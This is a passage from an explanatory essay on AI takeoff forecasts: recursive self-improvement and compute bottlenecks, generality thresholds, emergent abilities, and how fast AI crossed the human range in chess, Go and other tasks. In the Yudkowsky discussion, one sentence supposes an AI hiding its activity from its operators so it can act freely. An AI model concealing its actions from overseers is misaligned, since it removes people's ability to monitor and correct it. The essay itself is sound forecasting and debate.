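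That rate is poorly known. Of the four estimates he pooled, the highest is 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of science questions. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of computing power. If these were the only improvements left once computing power stopped growing, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the loop would fizzle quickly. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so he reached the 49% without accounting for one of the main obstacles.

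### How long does one round take?

The feedback equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately sped up research. In practice AI improves in rounds, because a better system has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

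A singularity is a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve passes every finite level. If each round of improvement adds a finite amount, a system needs infinitely many rounds before that date. Only finitely many fit if every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, however much each one adds. The length of a round must therefore shrink towards zero, fast enough for the total time to be finite. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up without limit. The speed explosion that Chalmers described meets this condition because each doubling of computer speed halves the length of the next round.

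The amount that each round adds hardly matters compared with how fast the rounds get shorter. Ord shows that a system that gains one fixed unit per round reaches a singularity if its rounds shrink fast enough, while a system that gains astronomically more per round never does if its rounds shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

Software can improve faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. If improved software in the worked example joins the research only at the end of each three-month training run, it is 28 times better than at the start after 18 months, when the continuous equation has already broken down. It is about 260 times better after two years and 11 million times better after three. Li and colleagues prove that in their models any fixed delay, however short, rules out a singularity, but growth like this is still abrupt enough for a threshold model.

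Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the generation time, the length of each round of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the program that manages its own prompts and tools in seconds, but that changes too little of the system to improve it much. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the rounds, become a very fast exponential once they reach their minimum length, and finally level off. He thinks AI companies should report their generation times, because doubling times don't reveal them. Even if the rounds stay the same length, the doubling time can fall towards zero if each round adds enough.

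### What could slow the loop

Experiments need computing power, which AI researchers can't produce just by thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu studied four AI firms, which used more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to pay. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and researchers, which would let extra researchers make up for a shortage of computing power. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive relative to pay. When they count such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity is about zero. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

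The evidence for both estimates is thin. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. The answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and Chan and colleagues think AI might find better ways to do it. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they make the largest models effectively bigger as fast as they reduce the computing power that experiments need.

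Software progress could speed up greatly even if computing power were scarce. According to Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if the elasticity were 0.83, so a decade's worth would take four months. One critic of the bottleneck argument argued that the ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling against the simple version of the bottleneck, but less so against the version in which research needs experiments near the largest scale.

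Training time is the most direct limit on the generation time, and the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training more efficient and could make the runs progressively shorter. Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either approach can shorten the generation time.

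Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the results. Much of AI research works the same way, since an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology depends more on experiments that are slow, noisy or expensive. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at work that nobody can score cleanly. The loop could therefore run fast inside AI research but produce systems that are still mediocre at other things.

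Some feedback loops make an explosion more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from progress in other fields of research and from extra output, which funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviews the possible bottlenecks, doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

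Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their argument about limits outside the AI system to this loop. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, won't lead to superintelligence. Their argument is more persuasive about deployment, and about fields like biology, than about AI research, where most of the work and much of the feedback are digital. A bottleneck outside the laboratory also wouldn't be enough to support the conclusion, because a system could become far better at research before anyone deployed it widely.

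In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. METR notes that some people use that term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Only the stronger kind would seriously test the thesis, whose proponents thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to such feedback. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automation were still too small to set off an explosion but were probably approaching the necessary level.

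### Why two different futures can look the same beforehand

Progress explodes only if AI does nearly all of the research and r is above 1 after allowing for fixed computing power. Until AI does nearly all of the research, people supply most of the effort, and r only affects how much progress a given growth in staff produces. If the research workforce grows 2.4-fold a year, about the rate Tadepalli uses, software doubles in efficiency about every 7 months at r = 1.4 and about every 12 months at r = 0.8. Both are steady exponential growth, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than these two rates do. After full automation, progress would accelerate at r = 1.4 and slow down at r = 0.8.

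Measuring r more precisely would help, but Ord shows that returns over a limited period can't determine whether progress will explode. Returns above 1 now could fall below it before the software has improved much, and returns below 1 could rise later. He suggests also tracking how the returns change and how far the generation time can fall. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that test the compute bottleneck while people still do the research, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

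## Could general ability appear suddenly after years of gradual progress?

A generality threshold needs only one mechanism that works in many domains at once, whereas an intelligence explosion needs AI that improves AI. If driving, law and chemistry each need their own solution, AI will learn them one at a time. But if they all depend mainly on the same way of learning, a system without it may be useful in a few areas and useless elsewhere, while the first system with it will become capable in most of them together. Yudkowsky writes that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once", and cites the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence.

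### One extra stack

The theory of computation has an example of such a mechanism. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and one stack, a memory in which it can reach only the item it stored last, can check whether the brackets in a formula match. It stores each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. It can't check whether a string contains some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, because it uses up its count of the a's while checking the b's. With a second stack, the machine can compute anything that any computer can, since two stacks together work like a tape that winds in both directions. A third stack adds nothing to what the machine can compute. Nobody could tell how much the second stack would add just from the list of problems that one-stack machines can solve.

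However, the result assumes unlimited time and memory. If each stack holds only ten items, the machine with two stacks is hardly more useful than the machine with one. ENIAC, an electronic computer finished in 1945, could in principle run any computation that fitted in its memory, but it did only about 5,000 additions a second. Computers changed the economy over decades, as they became faster and cheaper. Crossing a threshold in what machines can do in principle may therefore have gradual effects if the machines are still weak.

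### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano expects AI to cross any such threshold early and in a weak form. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so if many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will build it first. A slightly less intelligent AI should therefore come before an incredibly intelligent one, and it would already transform the world, with almost as much economic growth and military power. If someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it, and collecting the profits in between.

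He applies the same reasoning to generality. If generality is very useful, designers will build general systems as soon as they can, even if those systems cost more or run more slowly, so the first ones will be weak in other ways. He even suspected that people could already build AIs that would eventually learn anything, but too slowly for anyone to bother. He also thinks that past AI applications have depended little on any single key insight. He accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, and thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans arose because evolution had not selected for usefulness.

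Yudkowsky agrees that precursors always exist, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. Circumstances can also make a small difference decisive. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but one that could hide everything would be free to act. He thinks generality could plausibly appear first in a system weaker than a human. But developers could then give that system a hundred times the computing power, and it might already write code or do arithmetic far better than any early human could. Christiano's forecast requires a system general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to lead to something far more powerful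 within that time.

The disagreement is partly about whether the ingredients of intelligence add up or multiply. If 20 ingredients each contribute an equal share, a system with 19 of them achieves 95% of the result. But if the system works only when all 20 are in place, it achieves nothing until the last one is added.

Bitcoin, one of Yudkowsky's examples, looks like the second case at first. It started in January 2009 and drew on ideas for digital cash from the 1990s. He asks which currency had all but one of those ideas and a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year earlier. None did, probably because digital cash is worthless if people can spend the same coin twice, and nobody had fully implemented a way to prevent that without a central operator. But Bitcoin's own effect grew slowly. In May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and all bitcoins together weren't worth a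 billion dollars until 2013. Christiano said in the 2021 debate that a break depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. Bitcoin's slow growth shows that people built it well before that point.

Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a contest held every two years, the best programs scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Yudkowsky says only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, which supports his claim that a system with two thirds of the performance can be much less than two thirds as useful. To explain the jump in scores, Christiano says he expects progress to be easier where people have spent little, so a large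 laboratory that enters a small academic field can break its trend. An AI project would find this harder because it competes with an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each example concerns a single domain. They are evidence that a product may have to pass some level of quality before people use it, but they don't show that one discovery can bring many abilities at once.

### Byrnes's different kind of algorithm

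In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes a fast takeoff in which one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives the most detailed version of this scenario. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. He expects someone to discover a different algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

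Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million similar units. Its design fits in a small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any modification to it. They can also learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours with the brains they already have. Byrnes thinks that the future AI will learn new jobs in the same way, so neither people nor other AIs will need to adapt it to each one.

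He guesses that the new algorithm will need between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, and estimates that the equivalent step in "AI 2027" takes millions of person-years. This would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both points. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI. None of this requires AI to improve itself, although that could make the takeoff even faster.

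The way the new algorithm learns would leave little to see beforehand. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text. A system that has to work everything out for itself would be worse than language models for most of its development, and would attract little attention or money. By the time it could do intellectual work that they can't, most of the problems between it and superintelligence would already be solved. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more. The new system's developers might never release an early version, because cheap training would put them under little pressure to earn money and their time would be better spent improving it.

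Byrnes's model predicts less about the period before the break than the other threshold models so far. The bottleneck model, by contrast, implies that research speeds up inside AI companies. Byrnes expects language models to become better, cheaper and more widespread while people take them for granted, and he expects the break to come from a line of research that looks unimportant. Neither a boom nor a slump in language models would be strong evidence against his view. But his account rules out language models that found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He wrote in 2025 that people would find out "quite soon" whether he was right about the limits of language models.

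One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, the enormous rewards would have led someone to find it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive years after they could have, but points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also argues that money can't guarantee an idea by a particular date, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025 despite a $1 million prize.

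Christiano's continuity argument leads to the objection that AIs can run faster than people, and developers can enlarge and copy them, which could make up for a weak algorithm before it reaches human level. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require an obstacle that takes years to remove yet lets early versions do impressive things, and he can't see what it would be. But developers could plausibly combine an early, poor version of the new algorithm with a language model and sell the result while they work on its defects. Byrnes gives good reasons why the new algorithm alone would go unnoticed, but they apply much less to such a hybrid.

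In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander forecasts gradual progress. He argues that AI companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects companies to try the alternatives they already know of, and progress to resume at the same rate after a few months of confusion. He also estimates the wait for the next big idea using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If *T* years have passed since the last one, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

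The date is compatible with Byrnes's account, so the disagreement is over how good the new approach will be when it first attracts attention. Alexander notes that companies already have enough computers to train models the size of a human brain. That would shorten any delay, but it could make the break sharper, because a new algorithm would not have to wait for hardware as universal computers did after 1945.

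### Sudden abilities in language models

Research on language models provides some direct evidence about abrupt change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They list dozens of examples, including simple arithmetic, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. The scale at which an ability appears therefore varies between model families, and better training data can lower it.

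"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives an example that bears on Byrnes's argument. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind, later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, so the problem was a lack of scale rather than a missing mechanism.

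*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes much of the suddenness to how the tests are scored. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *L* steps right with probability *p*^*L*. A steady rise in *p* can then produce an abrupt rise in the score.

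| Chance that each step is right | Average errors in 100 steps | All 5 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 10 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.5% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong symbols and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The paper also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough measure. It doesn't claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

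However, all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a project that fails at step 90 of 100 may be useless. Smooth improvement inside the model can then produce a sudden change in its usefulness, much as Yudkowsky says of technology and its effects. Anyone who measured the error rate at each step could still predict the change.

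Some jumps remain even under smoother measures. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong symbols can be too lenient, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three sizes and tested them throughout training. On several tests, scores stayed near chance until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain value, largely regardless of the model's size. The turning point remained when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Prediction error falls smoothly, so developers can forecast when a model will reach a turning point, but only after someone has found that turning point.

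Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", is a more striking case. A small network learning a rule of arithmetic may soon get every training example right but only start getting new ones right much later. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with questions that require linking several real-world facts. Grokking shows that a change can be approaching within one training run while the test score is still flat. This isn't evidence that the whole field can stay flat for years, because developers train many models in different ways and at different sizes.

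Zhao and colleagues (2026), described in the same survey, found that luck affects the model size at which a jump appears. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting values. Near the critical size, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

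The jumps mostly disappear across many developers' models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed over 5,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition in any of the twelve tests it covered. This is good evidence about the field, but the sample consists of openly available models, so it would probably miss a break that happened first in one company's unreleased system.

Researchers have also developed ways to predict abilities before they are obvious. PassUntil has a model attempt a task until it succeeds, which can reveal a success rate of one in 10,000 that an ordinary test would record as zero. Other methods extrapolate from prediction error or from easier tasks. All of them need a known task and a series of related models, so they cannot be applied to an algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

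### One threshold or many small ones?

Many sudden changes can add up to smooth progress. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues (2023) that models learn language in discrete pieces. Suppose 1,000 abilities each appear abruptly, at points spread evenly over the roughly ten doublings in a thousandfold increase in computing power. Each doubling then adds about 100 abilities, so the total rises steadily. Now suppose 600 of them, also evenly spread, need a shared ingredient that arrives halfway. Only 200 abilities appear before then, and another 300 appear at once when it arrives. A generality threshold therefore requires many abilities to depend on the same missing ingredient, and a jump on a single test can't establish that they do.

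Learning from examples in the prompt may already have been a shared ingredient of this kind, since it seems to lie behind many abilities that looked separate. Lu and colleagues tested four families of language models on 22 tasks and, according to Berti and colleagues, found almost no emergent abilities unless the prompt contained worked examples. The exceptions were one test of memory and one of grammar. Yudkowsky said that a lot of things seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If that was a generality threshold, AI crossed it by 2020 with a system too weak to transform the economy, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

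Yudkowsky would deny that GPT-3 crossed the important threshold. In 2021 he called its generality "weirdly shallow", with a wide range but less depth than a chimpanzee's. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes a similar distinction between emergent capabilities, which it accepts language models may have, and emergent intelligence, which it considers unproven. It argues that a sudden rise in a score isn't enough to show emergence, and that researchers would also have to find a compact internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour.

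AI systems in 2026 are broad but uneven. A single model can write software, translate and help with research mathematics, yet still be unreliable on long projects whose results are hard to check. This pattern fits many small thresholds that depend on some of the same factors better than it fits a single threshold that AI has already passed. Sun and Wang's data also suggest this, since models that did well on broad reasoning tended to do well on general knowledge, while performance on mathematics and truthfulness varied more independently.

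AI systems could still lack another ability that many tasks depend on, such as continuing to learn on the job. If that lack causes all their remaining weaknesses, those weaknesses should shrink together once a system acquires the ability, even in areas where its developers gave it no special training. If the weaknesses have separate causes, developers will fix them one at a time, and each fix will do little for the rest.

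## Is human level a special point on the curve?

Many threshold models put the break somewhere near human level. This can mean that AI progress itself speeds up or slows down there, or that progress continues as before but its consequences change abruptly, because people are what AI replaces. The second claim doesn't require a bend in the capability curve. If machines improve steadily while human ability stays the same, machines will go from clearly worse than people to clearly better within a fairly short period, and most of the practical effects will come during or after that period.

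### Chess: steady ratings, sudden defeat

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the points on offer, where a draw counts as half a point. Suppose a program gains 54 rating points in a year. If it started 1,000 points behind its opponent, its expected score rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the two started level, it rises by almost eight percentage points.

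The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. The top rating on its list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year. Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. The next table gives the expected score of a player who stayed at that level throughout.

| Year | Best program's rating | Human's expected score |
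|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1827 | 99.7% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 98% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 96% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 80% |
| 2004 | 2800 | 57% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 43% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 10% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 1.5% |

The programs gained almost 500 points in the first ten years, but the human's chances fell by less than four percentage points. In the eight years after 2000, the human went from strong favourite to near-certain loser. At a steady 54 points a year, the fall from 90% to 10% would take 14 years. The actual fall was faster because of a leap of 303 points in 2008, which *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, counts as four years of ordinary progress. The Association had moved to faster computers just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, appeared, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress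 between 1984 and 2018.

Progress did not speed up when chess programs passed the best human. The top program's rating rose by 58 points a year up to 2006 and by 48 a year over the next 14 years. Extending the line from 1984 to 1995 would have predicted that a program would pass the best human rating, 2851, in about 2004, only two years too early. The change was predictable from the programs' ratings, but hardly from the champion's own results. But chess programs don't write better chess programs, so we can't infer from their history what happens when AI takes over AI research.

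Spending more money could bring the date forward. IBM's purpose-built computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, when the best program on the Swedish list was still 433 points below his peak rating, a gap of eight years at the average rate of improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) nevertheless dates superhuman chess to 2006, because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

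Losing to machines also didn't put human chess players out of work. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that human chess boomed after the machines won. People enjoy playing and watching other people. An abrupt loss of work requires customers who care only about the result.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend in Go?

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Go programs took less than two years to progress from being unable to beat the best humans to beating them, compared with about eight years for chess programs.

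In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, disagreed over how far AlphaGo departed from the trend. Christiano put earlier progress at about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, a stone being the unit of handicap in Go. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play, which put the gain close to the trend. The best humans were only another stone or two away, so he saw no great discontinuity in passing them.

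Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen handicap stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo, and then redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo's self-taught successor of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which was 16 years of progress in five at the old rate of 200 points a year. After subtracting at least two years for better hardware and something for the way self-play inflates ratings, he still guessed that the system was about ten years ahead of schedule.

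Most of the remaining dispute is about spending. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2200 on its smallest hardware to well over 3000 on its largest, a gain that would have taken at least four years at the earlier rate of progress. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. Nobody ran the older programs on comparable machines, so it is unclear how much of the leap came from better algorithms.

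AlphaGo and its successor were about a decade ahead of the trend when progress is plotted against time, but the jump may be much smaller when it is plotted against effort. That would fit Christiano's explanation of AlphaFold 2, that a large laboratory can break the trend in a field where people have spent little.

The leap also had no special connection to human level. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that a version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie five months earlier.

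### How long do machines take to cross the human range?

Machines take much longer to get from beginner to champion level than to pull ahead of the best human. In chess, this took about 49 years, starting with a program of roughly beginner strength in 1957. For Go, Grace gives more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the world champion fell ill and withdrew after six draws against the program Chinook. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) bases its starting date on conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs.

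Progress through the human range was faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five volunteers as beginners, and their median error in naming objects in photographs was 19%. The better of two trained experts got 5.1% wrong. Software passed the volunteers in 2012 and the expert in 2015. But progress can also be slow over a short stretch of the range. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems for detecting this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

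| Task | Part of the human range | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to best | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner to best | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | about 10 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained | 3 |

These figures depend heavily on who counts as a beginner. Much of the range in Go skill comes from practice. If an ordinary person could become a decent amateur with enough training, equally trained people might differ by only about ten stones, or ten years of progress at the old rate.

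Recent systems have crossed some ranges much faster. On the programming contest site Codeforces, which uses a rating similar to Elo, OpenAI put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 808 and its o3 model, early in 2025, at 2724. The best chess programs took over 40 years to go from 800 to 2700, though the two scales aren't equivalent. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best student team. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. METR's time horizons grew from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

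None of this requires progress to accelerate at human level. The time needed to cross the range is its width divided by the speed of progress, and AI companies have been raising that speed by spending more.

The width of the human range is also disputed. Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice, so AI should cross it almost at once. Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), found this intuitively strong but hard to reconcile with the decades machines had taken to cross the range in one field after another. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why the nearly identical design of human brains is little evidence that the range is narrow. Harmful mutations could make people differ in ability, just as breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, without making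 it any easier to improve on the most able people. Runners' bodies are nearly identical too, yet the fastest can run a mile in a quarter of the time a mediocre runner takes.

A wide range of human skill would spread the consequences over time. Each chess player went from beating the machines easily to having no chance in only a few years, but this happened to club players decades before it happened to Kasparov. Workers would also be affected at different times if AI overtook the less skilled long before the most skilled.

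### Engines and horses

Horses differ much less in what they can do, so engines could replace most of them within a few decades. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, reports that steam engines turned 0.5% of their fuel's heat into work in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. This is a 40-fold improvement in 150 years, or about 28% a decade, with the slowest progress in the last 50 years. The number of horses grew over that period, partly because horses had to haul the goods that railways delivered to stations. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms at the peak around 1915, 19 million in 1930, under 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960.

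In his 2025 essay "Horses", Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly, and that the same will happen with AI and people. The change he describes in his own job was faster than what happened with either horses or chess. He and other early employees used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from newer colleagues. Six months after the company's model Claude began to help, 80% of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He notes that answering questions was only part of his job.

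Jones exaggerates the speed of the horses' decline. He says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but official counts show a fall of about 60% in those years and nearly 90% over the 45 years after 1915. The steady curve also describes steam engines, which were too heavy and awkward for most farm work, whereas tractors with internal combustion engines caused most of the sudden fall. Machines replaced horses in one kind of work at a time. Electric trams, for example, replaced horse-drawn ones in American cities during the 1890s, well before tractors were practical on most farms.

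DeLong contrasts horses with coal miners. Better steam engines replaced horses but made miners' work more valuable, until oil took over from coal. Whether people resemble the horses or the miners depends on whether AI replaces their work or depends on it, and this can change. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages for a long time before it lowers them. Even in the worst case, the analogy with horses has limits. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding them, while people can own machines and vote on how to share the proceeds.

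### Could the curve itself bend at human level?

Progress could slow down at human level because language models learn from what people have written. That writing includes a lot of ordinary work, less by top experts and none by anyone better. Imitation may therefore bring AI quickly to human level and then stop helping. Go is a counterexample, because the first AlphaGo learned partly from human games and its successor became much stronger without them. But a Go program can easily check who won, and in fields without such checks, progress could plateau at human level.

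An AI's ability to do its makers' work could have the opposite effect. The relevant level is the combined ability of the people who build AI, at building AI. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano proposed asking how long an AI would need to improve itself into something vastly more powerful without human help, and guessed that this time halves every year. If so, waiting for a better AI saves time only while the process would take more than about 1.4 years (1/ln 2). Self-improvement would then take over from human research once it would take a year or two, with no sudden break when AI matches a person.

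Yudkowsky expects a much sharper transition. Like Turing, he compares AI to a nuclear pile, where a rise from 0.999 to 1.001 new neutrons per neutron turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. He thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself may come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. Cotra suggested that both men think AI below some level could never become great at this on its own, and that they disagree about how long the first AI above that level would take. If so, the break would depend on a particular ability, which AI might gain while well below or well above human level in other respects.

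Apart from these two mechanisms, it is hard to see why the curve should bend at human level. Evolution shaped the human brain under limits on energy and head size at birth that don't apply to a data centre. Chess programs' ratings went straight past the best human rating, and nothing in their design depended on what that rating was.

AI also has no single level to compare with the human one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions the assumption that minds can be ranked on one scale, on which forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence often rely. If abilities cross the human range at different times, the effects should arrive one at a time wherever customers can buy the abilities separately. But people will keep a job that needs all of them until the weakest one crosses that range, and by then the others may be so far ahead that the AI is much more powerful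 than the person it replaces. Suppose an AI's abilities all improve by 54 Elo points a year and its best is 1,000 points ahead of its worst. When the worst matches the top humans, the best will have been superhuman for 18 years.

### From most knowledge work to beyond the top experts

Alexander gives estimates for the last part of the human range in *My AI Opinions*, a list of his forecasts from 2026. He gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than strong AGI, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then estimates the time from there to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though not necessarily the same system in each. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four, and 75% that it takes less than ten.

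His main argument assumes no bend in the curve at human level. In many domains AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and the distance from expert level to beyond the best humans is shorter. Self-improvement could shorten it further. Shortages of computing power or of training data above human level could lengthen it, and so could uneven abilities. An AI might beat experts in a direct contest because it is far better than them in some ways, despite being very bad in others, but he thinks true genius requires many skills together.

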